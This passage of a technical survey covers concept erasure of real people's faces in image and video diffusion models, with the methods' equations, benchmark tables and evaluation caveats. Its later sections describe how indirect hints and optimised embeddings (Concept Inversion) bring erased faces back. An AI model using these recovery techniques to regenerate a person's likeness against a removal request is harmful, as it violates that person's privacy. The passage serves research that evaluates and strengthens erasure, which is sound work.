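Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, also replace the person with a substitute, but they start from research on continual learning, which usually tries to stop networks from forgetting old tasks as they learn new ones. Their training makes this quantity as large as possible:

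$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(x \mid \theta, c_f)\right] - \lambda \sum_i \frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 + \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\log p(x \mid \theta, c_r)\right]$$

The first term rewards the model for producing substitute pictures, drawn from $q$, when it receives the name to forget, $c_f$. The middle term penalises changes to the weights $\theta_i$, most heavily for those that matter most to the model's existing abilities, as measured by $F_i$. The last term rehearses other prompts, $c_r$, using pictures the original model generated. In a test on a small image model, leaving out rehearsal raised FID, a measure of how far generated pictures depart from real ones, from about 9 to 126.

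Training a diffusion model directly to make the real person's pictures less likely may not work, because training gives access only to a lower bound on the likelihood, and lowering that bound doesn't necessarily lower the likelihood itself. When Heng and Soh tried this on a simple model of handwritten digits, the model failed to forget the digit 0 and drew the other digits worse. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training on substitutes cannot make the original pictures more likely.

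Heng and Soh mapped "Brad Pitt" to pictures of "a middle aged man" and "Angelina Jolie" to "a middle aged woman". In a second version, they mapped both to clowns to show that the developer can choose any substitute. They then generated 1,000 pictures per person from 50 varied prompts containing the name and ran a celebrity detector on them, which is a face classifier trained on a fixed list of famous people.

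For Pitt, 10% of the pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 had no detectable face, compared with 6% after Selective Amnesia and 35% after ESD. The high share for ESD fits its target, which pushes the picture away from one face without supplying another. In the pictures that had a face, the detector's average probability for Pitt fell from 61% to 2% after ESD and to 7.5% after Selective Amnesia. Most of the Selective Amnesia faces scored very low and a few scored high.

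### Solving for new weights

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE, 2023) edits the cross-attention matrices that turn each text embedding into a key and a value. The developer lists names to erase, a substitute for each, and concepts to preserve. UCE then calculates new matrices that give each erased name roughly the output its substitute used to produce, while keeping the outputs for preserved concepts close to what they were. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, so it has an exact solution that requires no gradual training.

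The solution is easiest to follow for a single name with no list of concepts to preserve. Let $n$ be the embedding of "Albert Einstein" and $g$ that of "a man", both of length 1. Let $W$ be the old matrix, and let $\lambda$ set how strongly the calculation favours the old weights. For any other embedding $e$ of length 1, the new matrix gives

$$W_{\text{new}}\,e = We + \frac{s}{1+\lambda}\left(Wg - Wn\right),$$

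where $s$ is the cosine similarity between $e$ and $n$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the name's own output moves 91% of the way to the generic man's. An input with a similarity of 0.96, like that between the two spellings of Thandiwe Newton's name, gets 87% of the same shift. An input at right angles to the name, with $s = 0$, gets none.

Real encoders produce a separate vector for every token, so these percentages are only illustrative. Still, they show that the edit, unlike a list of blocked words, carries over to spellings the developer never entered. They also show that it has little effect on a prompt that gets the denoiser to produce Einstein's face through an embedding unlike that of his name.

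*Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on the same calculation. It repeats the edit several times and produces sparse matrices, in which many weights are zero.

### Suppressing attention or steering the picture

Forget-Me-Not, another method from 2023, also fine-tunes cross-attention, but it directly lowers the attention weights $a_{ij}$ for the person's name. As Pham and colleagues describe it, the program adds noise to a reference picture of the person, runs the denoiser with a prompt that contains the name, and records how strongly each position in the image draws on the name's tokens. It then fine-tunes the cross-attention layers to reduce the sum of the squares of those values.

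The attention weights at each position add up to 1, so any attention that "Einstein" loses goes to the other tokens. In "Albert Einstein walking in the street", the head then takes more of its text information from words like "walking" and "street". As with ESD, the developer doesn't specify a replacement.

Steering leaves the weights alone. A negative prompt is a list of things the user or developer doesn't want in the picture. It changes classifier-free guidance by replacing the unprompted prediction with the prediction for the unwanted name, $c_n$:

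$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_n, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_n, t)\right]$$

When the user asks for little besides the person, the prompt and the negative prompt can give the same prediction, such as 0.8. The bracket is then zero, and the result is 0.8 at any guidance strength. The program no longer exaggerates the likeness, but it still uses the prediction for the name.

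Safe Latent Diffusion keeps the unprompted prediction and puts its correction, $\gamma$, inside the bracket:

$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) - \gamma\right]$$

The program recalculates $\gamma$ at every step from the difference between the predictions for the prompt and for the unwanted concept. The method comes in four strengths, and Pham and colleagues found that the strongest could completely change what the picture showed.

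### What happens when the user types the name

Pham and colleagues applied all seven methods to Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 500 pictures for each person from a plain request for a photo by name, and counted how many a celebrity detector still identified as that person.

| Method | Brad Pitt | Angelina Jolie |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 90.2% | 91.6% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.0% | 0.8% |
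| Unified Concept Editing | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Ablating Concepts | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| Negative prompt | 43.2% | 46.2% |

Every method that changed the weights brought the rate below 10%, and most brought it close to zero. The negative prompt only halved it, perhaps because the request contained little besides the name, which would make the bracket cancel.

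These results show that prompting with the name no longer produces the person's likeness, but not whether the model can still generate the face, because the test used the same name as the edit. ESD learns from the name alone, UCE starts from the name's embedding, and Ablating Concepts uses prompts that contain the name. Selective Amnesia trains on pictures, but of other people. Forget-Me-Not is a partial exception because it uses pictures of the person, but it still suppresses attention to particular tokens.

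Defining a person by name means a developer doesn't need to collect photographs of someone who has asked to be removed, or find every picture of them in the training data. Gandikota and colleagues distinguished their aim from unlearning known training examples, because a model may have learned a concept from a large and unknown part of its data. But the training doesn't require the edit to prevent other ways of producing the face. *CRCE* (2025) similarly criticizes ESD for targeting one specific concept without accounting for others related to it in meaning.

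Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users could not circumvent their erasure even with access to the weights. Their method uses no filter that users could switch off, so the claim holds for that kind of circumvention. Tests with descriptions of the person and with optimised inputs are needed to show whether it also holds for other ways of asking for the face.

### Erasing a hundred people at once

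A developer who honours removal requests would have to erase many people from the same model. Running ESD a hundred times would be slow, and later edits could interfere with earlier ones. UCE can erase many names in one calculation, but famous people's names have related embeddings, so each edit also affects people the developer wants to keep.

MACE, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, scales better. For each person, it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE then merges the adapters with a closed-form calculation similar to UCE's and can erase up to 100 concepts together. It uses image segmentation to find where the concept appears in the picture, so that training suppresses attention there. Another component removes leftover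 associations with the erased concept.

MACE's test has become the usual benchmark. It takes 200 celebrities, erases 100 and tries to keep the other 100. Five templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the name, supply the prompts, and a celebrity detector measures how often it still recognises people in each group. To combine the two rates, let $A_e$ be the share of pictures in which the detector still recognises erased people and $A_s$ the share for people the model should keep. The overall score is a harmonic mean:

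$$H = \frac{2}{(1 - A_e)^{-1} + A_s^{-1}}$$

A method that ruins every face can't score well, because its $A_s$ would be close to zero. But all the prompts contain the name, so the benchmark measures how well a method handles many direct requests.

*UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko et al., 2026) replaced the hundred separate adapters with one hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. It takes CLIP's embedding of the prompt and produces an adapter for that prompt. For an erased celebrity, the adapter should steer the picture to "a man" or "a woman". For any other prompt, the adapter's weights should be close to zero.

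The training target combines the substitute from Ablating Concepts with the reversal from ESD. If the model predicts 0.3 for "a man" and 0.8 for the celebrity's name, then at strength 1 the target is $0.3 - (0.8 - 0.3) = -0.2$. This moves the prediction for the name past the one for "a man", further from the celebrity. One training run covers all the names and takes about two and a half hours on one consumer graphics card.

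*GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) switches its adapters on according to the developing picture rather than the prompt. For each person, it runs prompts about that person through the frozen model and finds the main directions in which the model's internal features vary. Training penalises an adapter for changing features in other directions. During generation, the method measures how far the current features lie along the person's directions and turns the adapter up or down to match. In principle this could catch a face that the user requested without a name, although the method still uses the name to find the directions.

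| Method | Base model | People erased | Erased people still recognised | Other people still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100 | 20.4% | 33.3% |
| MACE | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100 | 3.5% | 81.8% |
| UnHype | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100 | 0.5% | 86.4% |
| MACE | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 10 | 1.6% | 86.4% |
| MACE | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 50 | 3.1% | 78.6% |
| GRACE | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% |
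| GRACE | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20 | 2.2% | 86.9% |
| GRACE | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 50 | 3.3% | 83.0% |

The Stable Diffusion 1.4 figures come from Wójcik and colleagues and the others from Gong and colleagues, so they aren't directly comparable. MACE appears to preserve other people better after 100 erasures than after 50, probably because the two studies differ. Within the GRACE study, both methods noticeably lose more of the people they should keep as the list of erased names grows. At 50 names, MACE erases slightly better than GRACE but preserves less.

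A hundred names is still few for a popular service. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that another method, EMCID, can make more than 1,000 edits at once, though that figure is for concepts in general rather than people specifically.

MACE merges its changes into the model, but UnHype and GRACE keep the original weights frozen and adjust how much they intervene during generation. This also loses part of the appeal of weight editing, because someone who has the whole system on their own computer could presumably run the original model without the added parts.

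### Newer image and video models

Many erasure methods assume an older model design. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 predict a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move from noise to picture, instead of the noise. They also use shared attention layers, so they may have no separate cross-attention matrices to edit. ESD's target can be adapted by replacing noise with velocity, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which works on these newer models, describes ESD among its baselines. Other methods are harder to transfer. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* describes MACE as inapplicable to autoregressive generators because it depends on a diffusion model's denoising schedule.

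Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, designed an erasure method for these newer models and tested it mainly on FLUX.1 dev. The program keeps a frozen copy of the model and measures two distances for each prediction that the edited model makes for the name. One, $d_{\text{pos}}$, is the distance to the frozen model's prediction for a harmless substitute, and the other, $d_{\text{neg}}$, is the distance to its prediction for the person. Training reduces

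$$\max\left(0,\; d_{\text{pos}} - \eta\, d_{\text{neg}}\right).$$

With $\eta = 1$, the loss reaches zero as soon as the prediction is at least as close to the substitute as to the person. If the substitute's value were 0.3 and the person's 0.8, any prediction up to 0.55 would give zero loss. ESD would instead keep training towards a specific value on the far side of the unprompted prediction. GEM also concentrates on the early steps of generation. For celebrities, it used only the first five steps of each run, and the whole edit took about a minute.

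Grebe and colleagues erased Albert Einstein and, separately, Angela Merkel, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge 100 pictures for each. It recognised Einstein in one picture after GEM, one after ESD and none after UCE, which they had adapted to FLUX. It did not recognise Merkel in any picture after any of the three methods. The methods differed more in their effect on other people. After the Einstein edit, Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama remained recognisable in 83% of pictures with GEM, 77% with UCE and 55% with ESD.

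UCE's 12-second calculation worked about as well as GEM for removing a named person from FLUX. It barely reduced nudity, which appeared in 73 of 100 pictures from simple prompts, compared with 77 from the unedited model. A celebrity may be easier to erase on this kind of test because every request uses the same name, whereas users can ask for nudity in many different words. Grebe and colleagues did not test whether GEM resists deliberate attempts to get round it.

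For video, *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) intervenes during generation. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Individual features are meant to correspond to something specific, such as one person's face.

They trained the autoencoder on activity from a video model, then compared prompts that did and did not include a given person to find the features specific to that person. A feature counts as specific only if it responds more strongly to that person than to the background or to any of the others. As the model generates a video, those features show where the person is appearing, and the program applies the equivalent of a negative prompt only in that part of the frame:

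$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - s\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_{\text{safe}})\right] \odot M_t$$

The mask $M_t$ is 1 where the person appears and 0 elsewhere, $c_{\text{safe}}$ is a prompt for a harmless alternative, and $\odot$ denotes position-by-position multiplication. The original prediction is unchanged outside the mask, and inside it the result equals the prediction for the alternative when $s = 1$.

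Wang and colleagues tested this on Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Queen Elizabeth and Taylor Swift, with 200 prompts each. A celebrity detector still identified the erased person at an average rate of 8% on CogVideoX-5B and 19.2% on HunyuanVideo, two text-to-video models. The method also didn't fully separate the people. On average, about 76% of the activity in the features assigned to one person came from videos of that person, and the rest from videos of the other four.

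## Does an erased model still respond to hints about the person?

Most erasure methods bring the recognition rate close to zero when the prompt contains the person's name. But users can also hint at the person by mentioning their job, a famous work, a public event or a nickname, and the edit may not have covered any of those words. To measure whether such hints still work, researchers have to decide whether each of hundreds or thousands of generated pictures shows the person. They usually use software for this, and the choice of software can change the result.

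### Deciding whose face it is

Many studies use a celebrity detector, often an open-source one from the GIF company GIPHY. A picture usually counts as showing the erased person only if the detector gives that person the highest probability of anyone on its list. The detector can't assess anyone missing from the list, including nearly everyone who isn't famous. A strong likeness also counts as erased if a lookalike scores slightly higher.

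A picture with no face also counts as a successful erasure. To check how often this happens, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, erased one, five or ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods, then used the erased people's names to generate 250 pictures of them in each setting. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) produced a detectable face in more than 98% of pictures, but Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) did so in only 66.0% to 73.6%. At ESD's lowest rate, 85 of the 250 pictures had no detectable face and still counted as successes. Heng and Soh had seen the same tendency with Brad Pitt.

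Dividing by the number of pictures with a face gives a fairer rate. If the detector recognised the person in 5 of those 250 pictures, the rate would be 2% of all pictures but 3% of the 165 with a face. The correction is small when the rate is near zero, but it matters more for hints, which can work fairly often. Replacing people with empty scenes is also a problem with an erasure, and the recognition rate doesn't measure it.

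Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, can check pictures for people who are not on any detector's list. When Grebe and colleagues tested their erasure of Einstein and Merkel, they asked Gemini whether each picture showed the named person and searched the reply for "yes". Anything else counted as a no, so if Gemini declined to identify a real person, the refusal would count as a successful erasure. A reply containing the word "eyes" could also be miscounted as a yes, because "eyes" contains "yes". Running Gemini on pictures from the unedited model would show whether refusals are common.

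A judge that is given a reference photograph doesn't need to be able to recognize the person already. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen2.5-VL compare each generated picture with a photograph and score the resemblance from 0 to 4, then converted the scores to percentages. A score of 1, meaning "almost certainly not the same person", becomes 25%. An average of 25% could therefore mean that one picture in four was a perfect likeness, or that none was.

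Two judges can also disagree widely about the same pictures. In a test on nudity, Farashah and colleagues found that a body-part detector flagged 67.9% of one set of FLUX pictures, while a vision-language model trained for safety assessment flagged 11.5%. After erasure, many of the pictures the detector flagged showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. Judges of faces may not differ as much, but results from a single judge still call for some caution.

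CLIP similarity is a weaker measure of identity because it covers the whole picture, including the clothes and background. Researchers use it to compare a picture with its prompt or with the original model's picture. When Pham, Truong and colleagues erased the actor Henry Cavill with seven existing methods, AGE had the lowest similarity to the original pictures, which suggests the best erasure, but also the highest resemblance score, which suggests the worst. ACE had the highest similarity but a resemblance score of only 0.48%.

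Human raters come closest to answering the legal question of whether viewers would take the picture to be of that person. But they need a photograph to identify anyone they don't already know, and telling them whom to look for may make them more willing to see a resemblance. They are also too slow for a test with thousands of pictures.

In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) surveyed the measures used in 20 earlier papers on erasure and found little consistency. Five papers used a measure that appeared in no other paper. Only two reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that bring the erased concept back.

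### Finding a hint that works

A hint that fails on an erased model is informative only if it worked before the erasure. Suppose the edited model draws the person in 2% of pictures. If the original model did so in 80%, the edit has blocked the hint. If the original did so in only 3%, the hint barely worked to begin with, so the test provides almost no evidence about the edit.

The simplest safeguard is to try each prompt on the original model first. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) kept a prompt only if the original model produced the target concept in all five images, each generated from a different latent seed. It then drew 200 prompts per concept from those that passed. The concepts were nudity, styles and objects, but the same procedure would suit hints about people. Because it selects unusually strong prompts, the results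 would better reflect what a determined user could do than what a typical user would get on a first attempt.

*EMMA* (2025), a benchmark covering celebrities and four other kinds of concept, includes short and long indirect prompts. A language model first describes the concept in one sentence without using its name or a variant of it, then expands that sentence into a longer description. Its instructions are to keep the descriptions "indirect" and "subtle". This makes the test of oblique wording realistic, but some descriptions may be too subtle for any image generator to understand. *EMMA* also reports a human evaluation of these prompts, with separate results for each kind of concept.

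Fuchi and Takagi automated the search for working hints. GPT-4o writes a prompt that avoids the concept's name but mentions things strongly associated with it, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates a picture from the prompt. If a smaller version of GPT-4o doesn't detect the concept in the picture, GPT-4o is given the failed prompt and writes another, up to five times. Among their four celebrities, they used this search only for Shinzo Abe, the former Japanese prime minister. The prompts for Donald Trump, Emma Watson and Angela Merkel came from an existing collection, ImplicitBench, and may not all have passed the same check.

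### Four famous people without their names

Fuchi and Takagi then ran the hints on models edited with 11 erasure methods, one erased concept at a time, and generated five pictures per prompt. Their score for each picture is

$$M_2 = \lambda \cos\left(E(x_{\text{original}}), E(x_{\text{erased}})\right).$$

Here $E$ turns a picture into an embedding, and the cosine measures how similar the edited model's picture is to the original model's. The factor $\lambda$ is 0 if two automatic checks both find the erased person in the edited model's picture, and 1 otherwise. A good edit should remove the person and leave the rest of the scene alone, so higher scores are better.

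| Method | Trump | Abe | Watson | Merkel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| SalUn | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| UCE | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| MACE | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| SPM | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
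| SDD | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

ESD's score of 0.00 for Trump means the checks found him in every picture. Ablating Concepts and SalUn, another fine-tuning method, did almost as badly. All three had erased him successfully when the prompt contained his name. The other eight methods scored between 0.58 and 0.76 for Trump, and no method scored close to zero for the other three people. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that erasing celebrities is not especially difficult and that most methods resist rephrasing.

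The averages hide how serious the failures are. ESD's average of 0.55 is close to UCE's 0.58, but ESD failed completely against hints about Trump, while UCE largely withstood them. A developer who had promised to remove Trump would care much more about the Trump score than the average.

The middling scores are harder to interpret because they aren't success rates. A score of 0.6 could come from pictures that differ somewhat from the originals and never show the person, or from pictures that closely resemble the originals and sometimes show them. SDD damaged the model so badly that its pictures matched ordinary captions only about a third as well as the original model's, yet it still averaged 0.48 for celebrities.

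The checks may also have missed some likenesses. One relies on a caption by GPT-4o, which was told to describe objects, styles and positions, with no mention of naming people. If GPT-4o described a picture of Merkel as "a woman in a blazer", the picture would presumably count as free of Merkel even if anyone could recognise her. Fuchi and Takagi acknowledge that safety training can prevent the models they used from giving the expected answers. Captions can also fail to identify subjects that aren't people. When four captioning models described a picture of moai, the stone heads of Easter Island, only GPT-4o used the word "moai". The zero for Trump shows that the checks could identify him, but it is less clear whether they could identify Abe or Merkel as reliably.

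Erasure worked much less well on artistic styles. Nearly every method removed a style when the prompt named the artist, but hints brought Van Gogh's style back in every picture for seven of the 11 methods. A model that had supposedly lost "Van Gogh style" still produced it when asked for a starry night, the subject of one of his best-known paintings. The style of Greg Rutkowski, a contemporary fantasy artist, was much harder to recover, with scores from 0.55 to 0.92. He probably has no painting whose subject evokes his style as strongly.

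ESD, Ablating Concepts and SalUn were also the three weakest methods against hints about Pikachu and Iron Man, so their failure on Trump is probably not due only to the prompts used for him.

### Training on more than the name

One response is to train the erasure on more varied prompts. Pham, Truong and colleagues argue that a bare name covers only a small part of a concept, since people can also refer to Barack Obama as the first Black US president. Their method, Diversified Unlearning, is an addition to existing erasure methods. A language model writes a set of contexts, such as "waving" or "smiling", and the researchers keep those in which the original model reliably draws the person. For methods that train the model's predictions, the erasure then reduces

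$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{s,\text{name}}, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_{s,\text{man}}, t)\right\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $s$ is a context and $\theta^*$ again marks the frozen original. The prediction for "Henry Cavill waving" should move towards the original prediction for "a man waving". Because both prompts include the waving, the training has less reason to change it.

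The experiment erased ten celebrities at once, including Margot Robbie, Brad Pitt and Elon Musk. The 2,000 test prompts covered eight levels. The first five ranged from the name alone, through a simple action and scenes with other people, to a long description, such as the person jogging across a bridge at dawn beside a man in a campaign T-shirt. The last three asked for close-up, half-body and full-body views. The table gives average resemblance scores for the erased people and for other celebrities whom the model should still be able to draw.

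| Method | Erased people, usual training | Erased people, varied training | Other people, usual training | Other people, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.78% | 5.50% | 31.68% | 46.15% |
| UCE | 4.48% | 2.83% | 31.42% | 24.40% |
| AP | 13.55% | 6.10% | 14.97% | 51.15% |
| ACE | 29.45% | 13.53% | 76.72% | 75.05% |

Varied training roughly halved the resemblance for three of the four methods, and for ESD and AP it also preserved other people much better. A fifth method, AGE, improved from 18.84% to 12.59%. In a separate test on Cavill, five contexts were enough to cut ESD's score from 8.20% to 0.35%.

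The gains for UCE don't seem to come from varied meanings. UCE calculates its edit directly from embeddings, so Pham, Truong and colleagues mixed 0.1% of related embeddings, such as "a man", into the embedding of the name. Mixing in random noise instead gave almost the same resemblance score for erased people, 2.85%, and preserved others better, at 36.95%.

All eight levels contain the celebrity's name, so the test covers longer and more varied requests by name but provides little evidence about hints that omit it. The results do show how closely an edit can depend on the wording used in training. Methods trained in the usual way did slightly better on the bare name, while those with varied training did better at most other levels. The pattern was clearer in a parallel test on five objects, including a church and a parachute. After ordinary ESD, the object was absent from the classifier's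 top five guesses for 93.4% of pictures from simple prompts, but for only 64.4% when the prompt added a scene. With varied training, the figures were 69.2% and 86.4%.

Pham, Truong and colleagues tested a prompt that left out the name of Mario, the video game character. They described him as a short Italian plumber with a hat, moustache, overalls and gloves, and mentioned the game's setting and publisher.

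| Method | Plain request by name | Description, usual training | Description, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.63% | 77.25% | 84.63% |
| ESD | 9.75% | 48.50% | 59.13% |
| AP | 6.13% | 38.13% | 33.75% |
| AGE | 7.38% | 15.38% | 9.38% |
| ACE | 0.00% | 1.38% | 5.25% |

An ordinary description raised UCE's resemblance score from about 10% to 77%. Varied training reduced the score for two methods and raised it for three, perhaps because the varied prompts all contained the name "Mario". ACE resisted the description with either kind of training, so a method can block both a name and a description, at least for this character.

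Some of the resemblance may come from the prompt itself. The judge's instructions include costume and colours, and a model that had never encountered Mario could still draw a moustached plumber in a red hat and blue overalls. Mario is also unusually easy to describe, whereas an actor's hair, age and build match those of thousands of people. A hint about a real person therefore usually has to rely on what the model has learned to associate with them.

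### Why a hint can miss a face the model can still draw

An image generator learns to associate hints with people from the captions of its training pictures. Suppose one in ten of the training pictures whose captions resemble a hint shows a particular actor. A model that had learned the data perfectly would draw that actor about once in ten attempts. A tester who generated five pictures would then get none of the actor 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), even with no erasure. Classifier-free guidance changes these odds in practice, and may favour either the actor or a more typical face.

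Hints work best when they have few possible answers. Fuchi and Takagi asked the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a musician in front of "a landmark of Paris" and got the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe. By contrast, they cite an earlier finding that a prompt for an oil painting of a model produced a nude about 13% of the time. A request for an American president has dozens of correct answers, but adding a particular election or event may narrow them to one. That extra detail helps only if the training captions paired it with the president often enough for the model to learn the connection.

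Longer prompts don't necessarily make the erased person more likely to appear. In a busy scene, the words that point to the person have less influence because others describe the bridge, the dawn light and the companion. Pham, Truong and colleagues say this dilutes the identity signal, and that the scene increasingly dominates as the picture develops. They saw the effect in training too, where moderately complex contexts gave the best erasure and the most elaborate ones did worse. A long scene may also leave the face too small for a detector to recognise, in which case the picture counts as a successful erasure.

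All of this can happen even if the model has kept the face. UCE, for instance, has little effect on a description whose embedding is unlike that of the name. If the description strongly evokes the person, the model can draw almost the same face as before the edit. A description that evokes them weakly produces a stranger, much as it would have before the edit. Optimised prompts and embeddings are designed to evoke the face more reliably.

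The range of embeddings that produce a concept can also be fairly wide. Pham, Truong and colleagues took an unedited model and added random noise to the embedding of a prompt for a church. At a noise ratio of 0.3, a classifier's top label was still "church" for 75% of the pictures, compared with 86% with no noise. An edit that moved only the exact embedding of a name would leave many nearby inputs that still produced the concept.

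Results differ between people even when the prompt includes the name. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased three celebrities separately, then requested pictures of each with another celebrity. The figures are the share of pictures in which the GIPHY detector still recognised the erased person.

| Method | Anna Kendrick | Elon Musk | Bill Clinton |
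|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.00% | 58.00% | 5.33% |
| ESD-x | 0.67% | 26.67% | 4.00% |
| MACE | 10.00% | 0.00% | 8.00% |
| UCE | 0.00% | 2.00% | 0.00% |

Musk was by far the hardest of the three for SPM and ESD-x to erase, but the easiest for MACE. The difficulty therefore varies with the method and isn't a fixed property of the person, such as fame. It presumably depends on both how the method changes the model and how the model represents the person's name.

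Most of the people in these tests are also extremely famous. The ten celebrities in the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), for example, include Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and David Beckham. A lesser-known actor might have just enough captioned pictures for the model to learn the name, but few of those captions might mention any one role or event. Hints would then probably fail more often, though mainly because the model had never learned to associate them strongly with the actor. An edit has far more associations to break for someone like Trump, whose name, office and public appearances all occur in many captions.

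## How do optimised inputs bring an erased face back?

If a hint fails on an erased model, the model may have lost the face, or the hint may have been too weak. A text-side attack reduces that doubt by searching automatically for words or embeddings that make the model produce the erased concept. Researchers mostly run these attacks on open models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, where they can inspect every part. The main attacks date from 2023 and are still standard tests. For example, *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) uses three of them to test a new erasure method.

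### Learning a new word for a face

Pham and colleagues introduced Concept Inversion in 2023, a method that searches for an embedding rather than for words. It builds on textual inversion, which lets users teach a generator a new word (for their own cat, say) from a few pictures. The tester needs the erased model's weights and some photographs of the person; Pham and colleagues used 25 for each identity.

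The tester adds a made-up word to the model's vocabulary and uses it in the prompt in place of the person's name. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the word's embedding is a list of 768 numbers, and a program searches for values that bring back the face.

It takes one of the photographs, adds random noise to its latent, and has the erased model predict that noise with the made-up word in the prompt. It then works out how a small change in each of the 768 numbers would affect the error, and moves them all slightly in the direction that reduces it. Repeating this with different photographs and amounts of noise, it looks for

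$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_v, t)\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $v$ is the new embedding, $c_v$ is the encoded prompt that contains it, and $\theta$ stands for the weights of the erased model.

Concept Inversion reduces the same error that the developer reduced when training the generator, but it changes only the embedding, whereas training changed hundreds of millions of weights. Suppose the true noise at one position is 0.5 and the model predicts 0.8, a squared error of 0.09. If a small change to the embedding brings the prediction to 0.7, the error falls to 0.04, and the program continues in that direction. The embedding of "Brad Pitt" would work poorly, because the edit has spoiled the predictions the model makes from it. The search has to find another embedding, if one exists, that still makes Pitt's photographs easier to denoise.

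This procedure worked without changes on the five methods that edit weights, but failed on negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, which steer the picture during generation. For these two, Pham and colleagues searched instead for a new word whose steered prediction would match the unsteered prediction for the person's name.

### Pitt and Jolie after recovery

Pham and colleagues then repeated their test on Pitt and Jolie, generating 500 pictures per person from each model using the learned embedding instead of the name. The table shows how often the celebrity detector recognised the right person.

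| Method | Name, average | Learned embedding, Pitt | Learned embedding, Jolie | Learned embedding, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | 1.9% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 76.6% |
| Negative prompt | 44.7% | 71.4% | 75.2% | 73.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 5.0% | 71.8% | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Selective Amnesia | 4.8% | 66.6% | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.0% | 59.4% | 65.2% | 62.3% |
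| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.4% | 61.2% | 60.1% | 60.7% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.3% | 52.8% | 41.2% | 47.0% |

Before erasure, the detector recognised the two actors in 90.9% of pictures on average. Erasure reduced this to 8.15%, and Concept Inversion raised it to 67.13% according to the paper, although the individual figures in its table average 65.6%. Negative prompts account for most of the 8.15%, and without them the average after erasure was about 2%.

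Unified Concept Editing (UCE) shows the clearest contrast between prompting with a name and prompting with a learned embedding. The edited model never drew Brad Pitt or Angelina Jolie in 1,000 pictures when the prompt contained the name, but with the same weights it drew a recognisable Pitt or Jolie in more than half of the pictures when the prompt contained the learned embedding.

The order of the methods in the table is less reliable. Pham and colleagues themselves had to adapt some methods to faces. They ran UCE without the part that protects other concepts, and tuned Forget-Me-Not until it seemed to work. The paper also gives two different accounts of which version of Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) they used for faces, and the versions differ in how much the erasure depends on the name. The test covers only two people, both extremely famous.

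Pham and colleagues concluded that their attack could fully circumvent all seven erasure methods, but their results for objects don't support a claim that strong. Averaged over ten kinds of object and all seven methods, a classifier's accuracy rose from about 10% after erasure to 58% after recovery. But with Forget-Me-Not, accuracy stayed at zero for churches and English springer spaniels. They report that models that resisted the attack sometimes also drew unrelated subjects badly, so some of the resistance may have come from general damage to the models.

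*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Concept Inversion attack on ESD and got different results. It recovered the tench, a freshwater fish, in 40% of cases, compared with 59.7% in the original study, and Van Gogh's style in only 8%. It did not repeat the test on faces.

### Did the face come from the model or the photographs?

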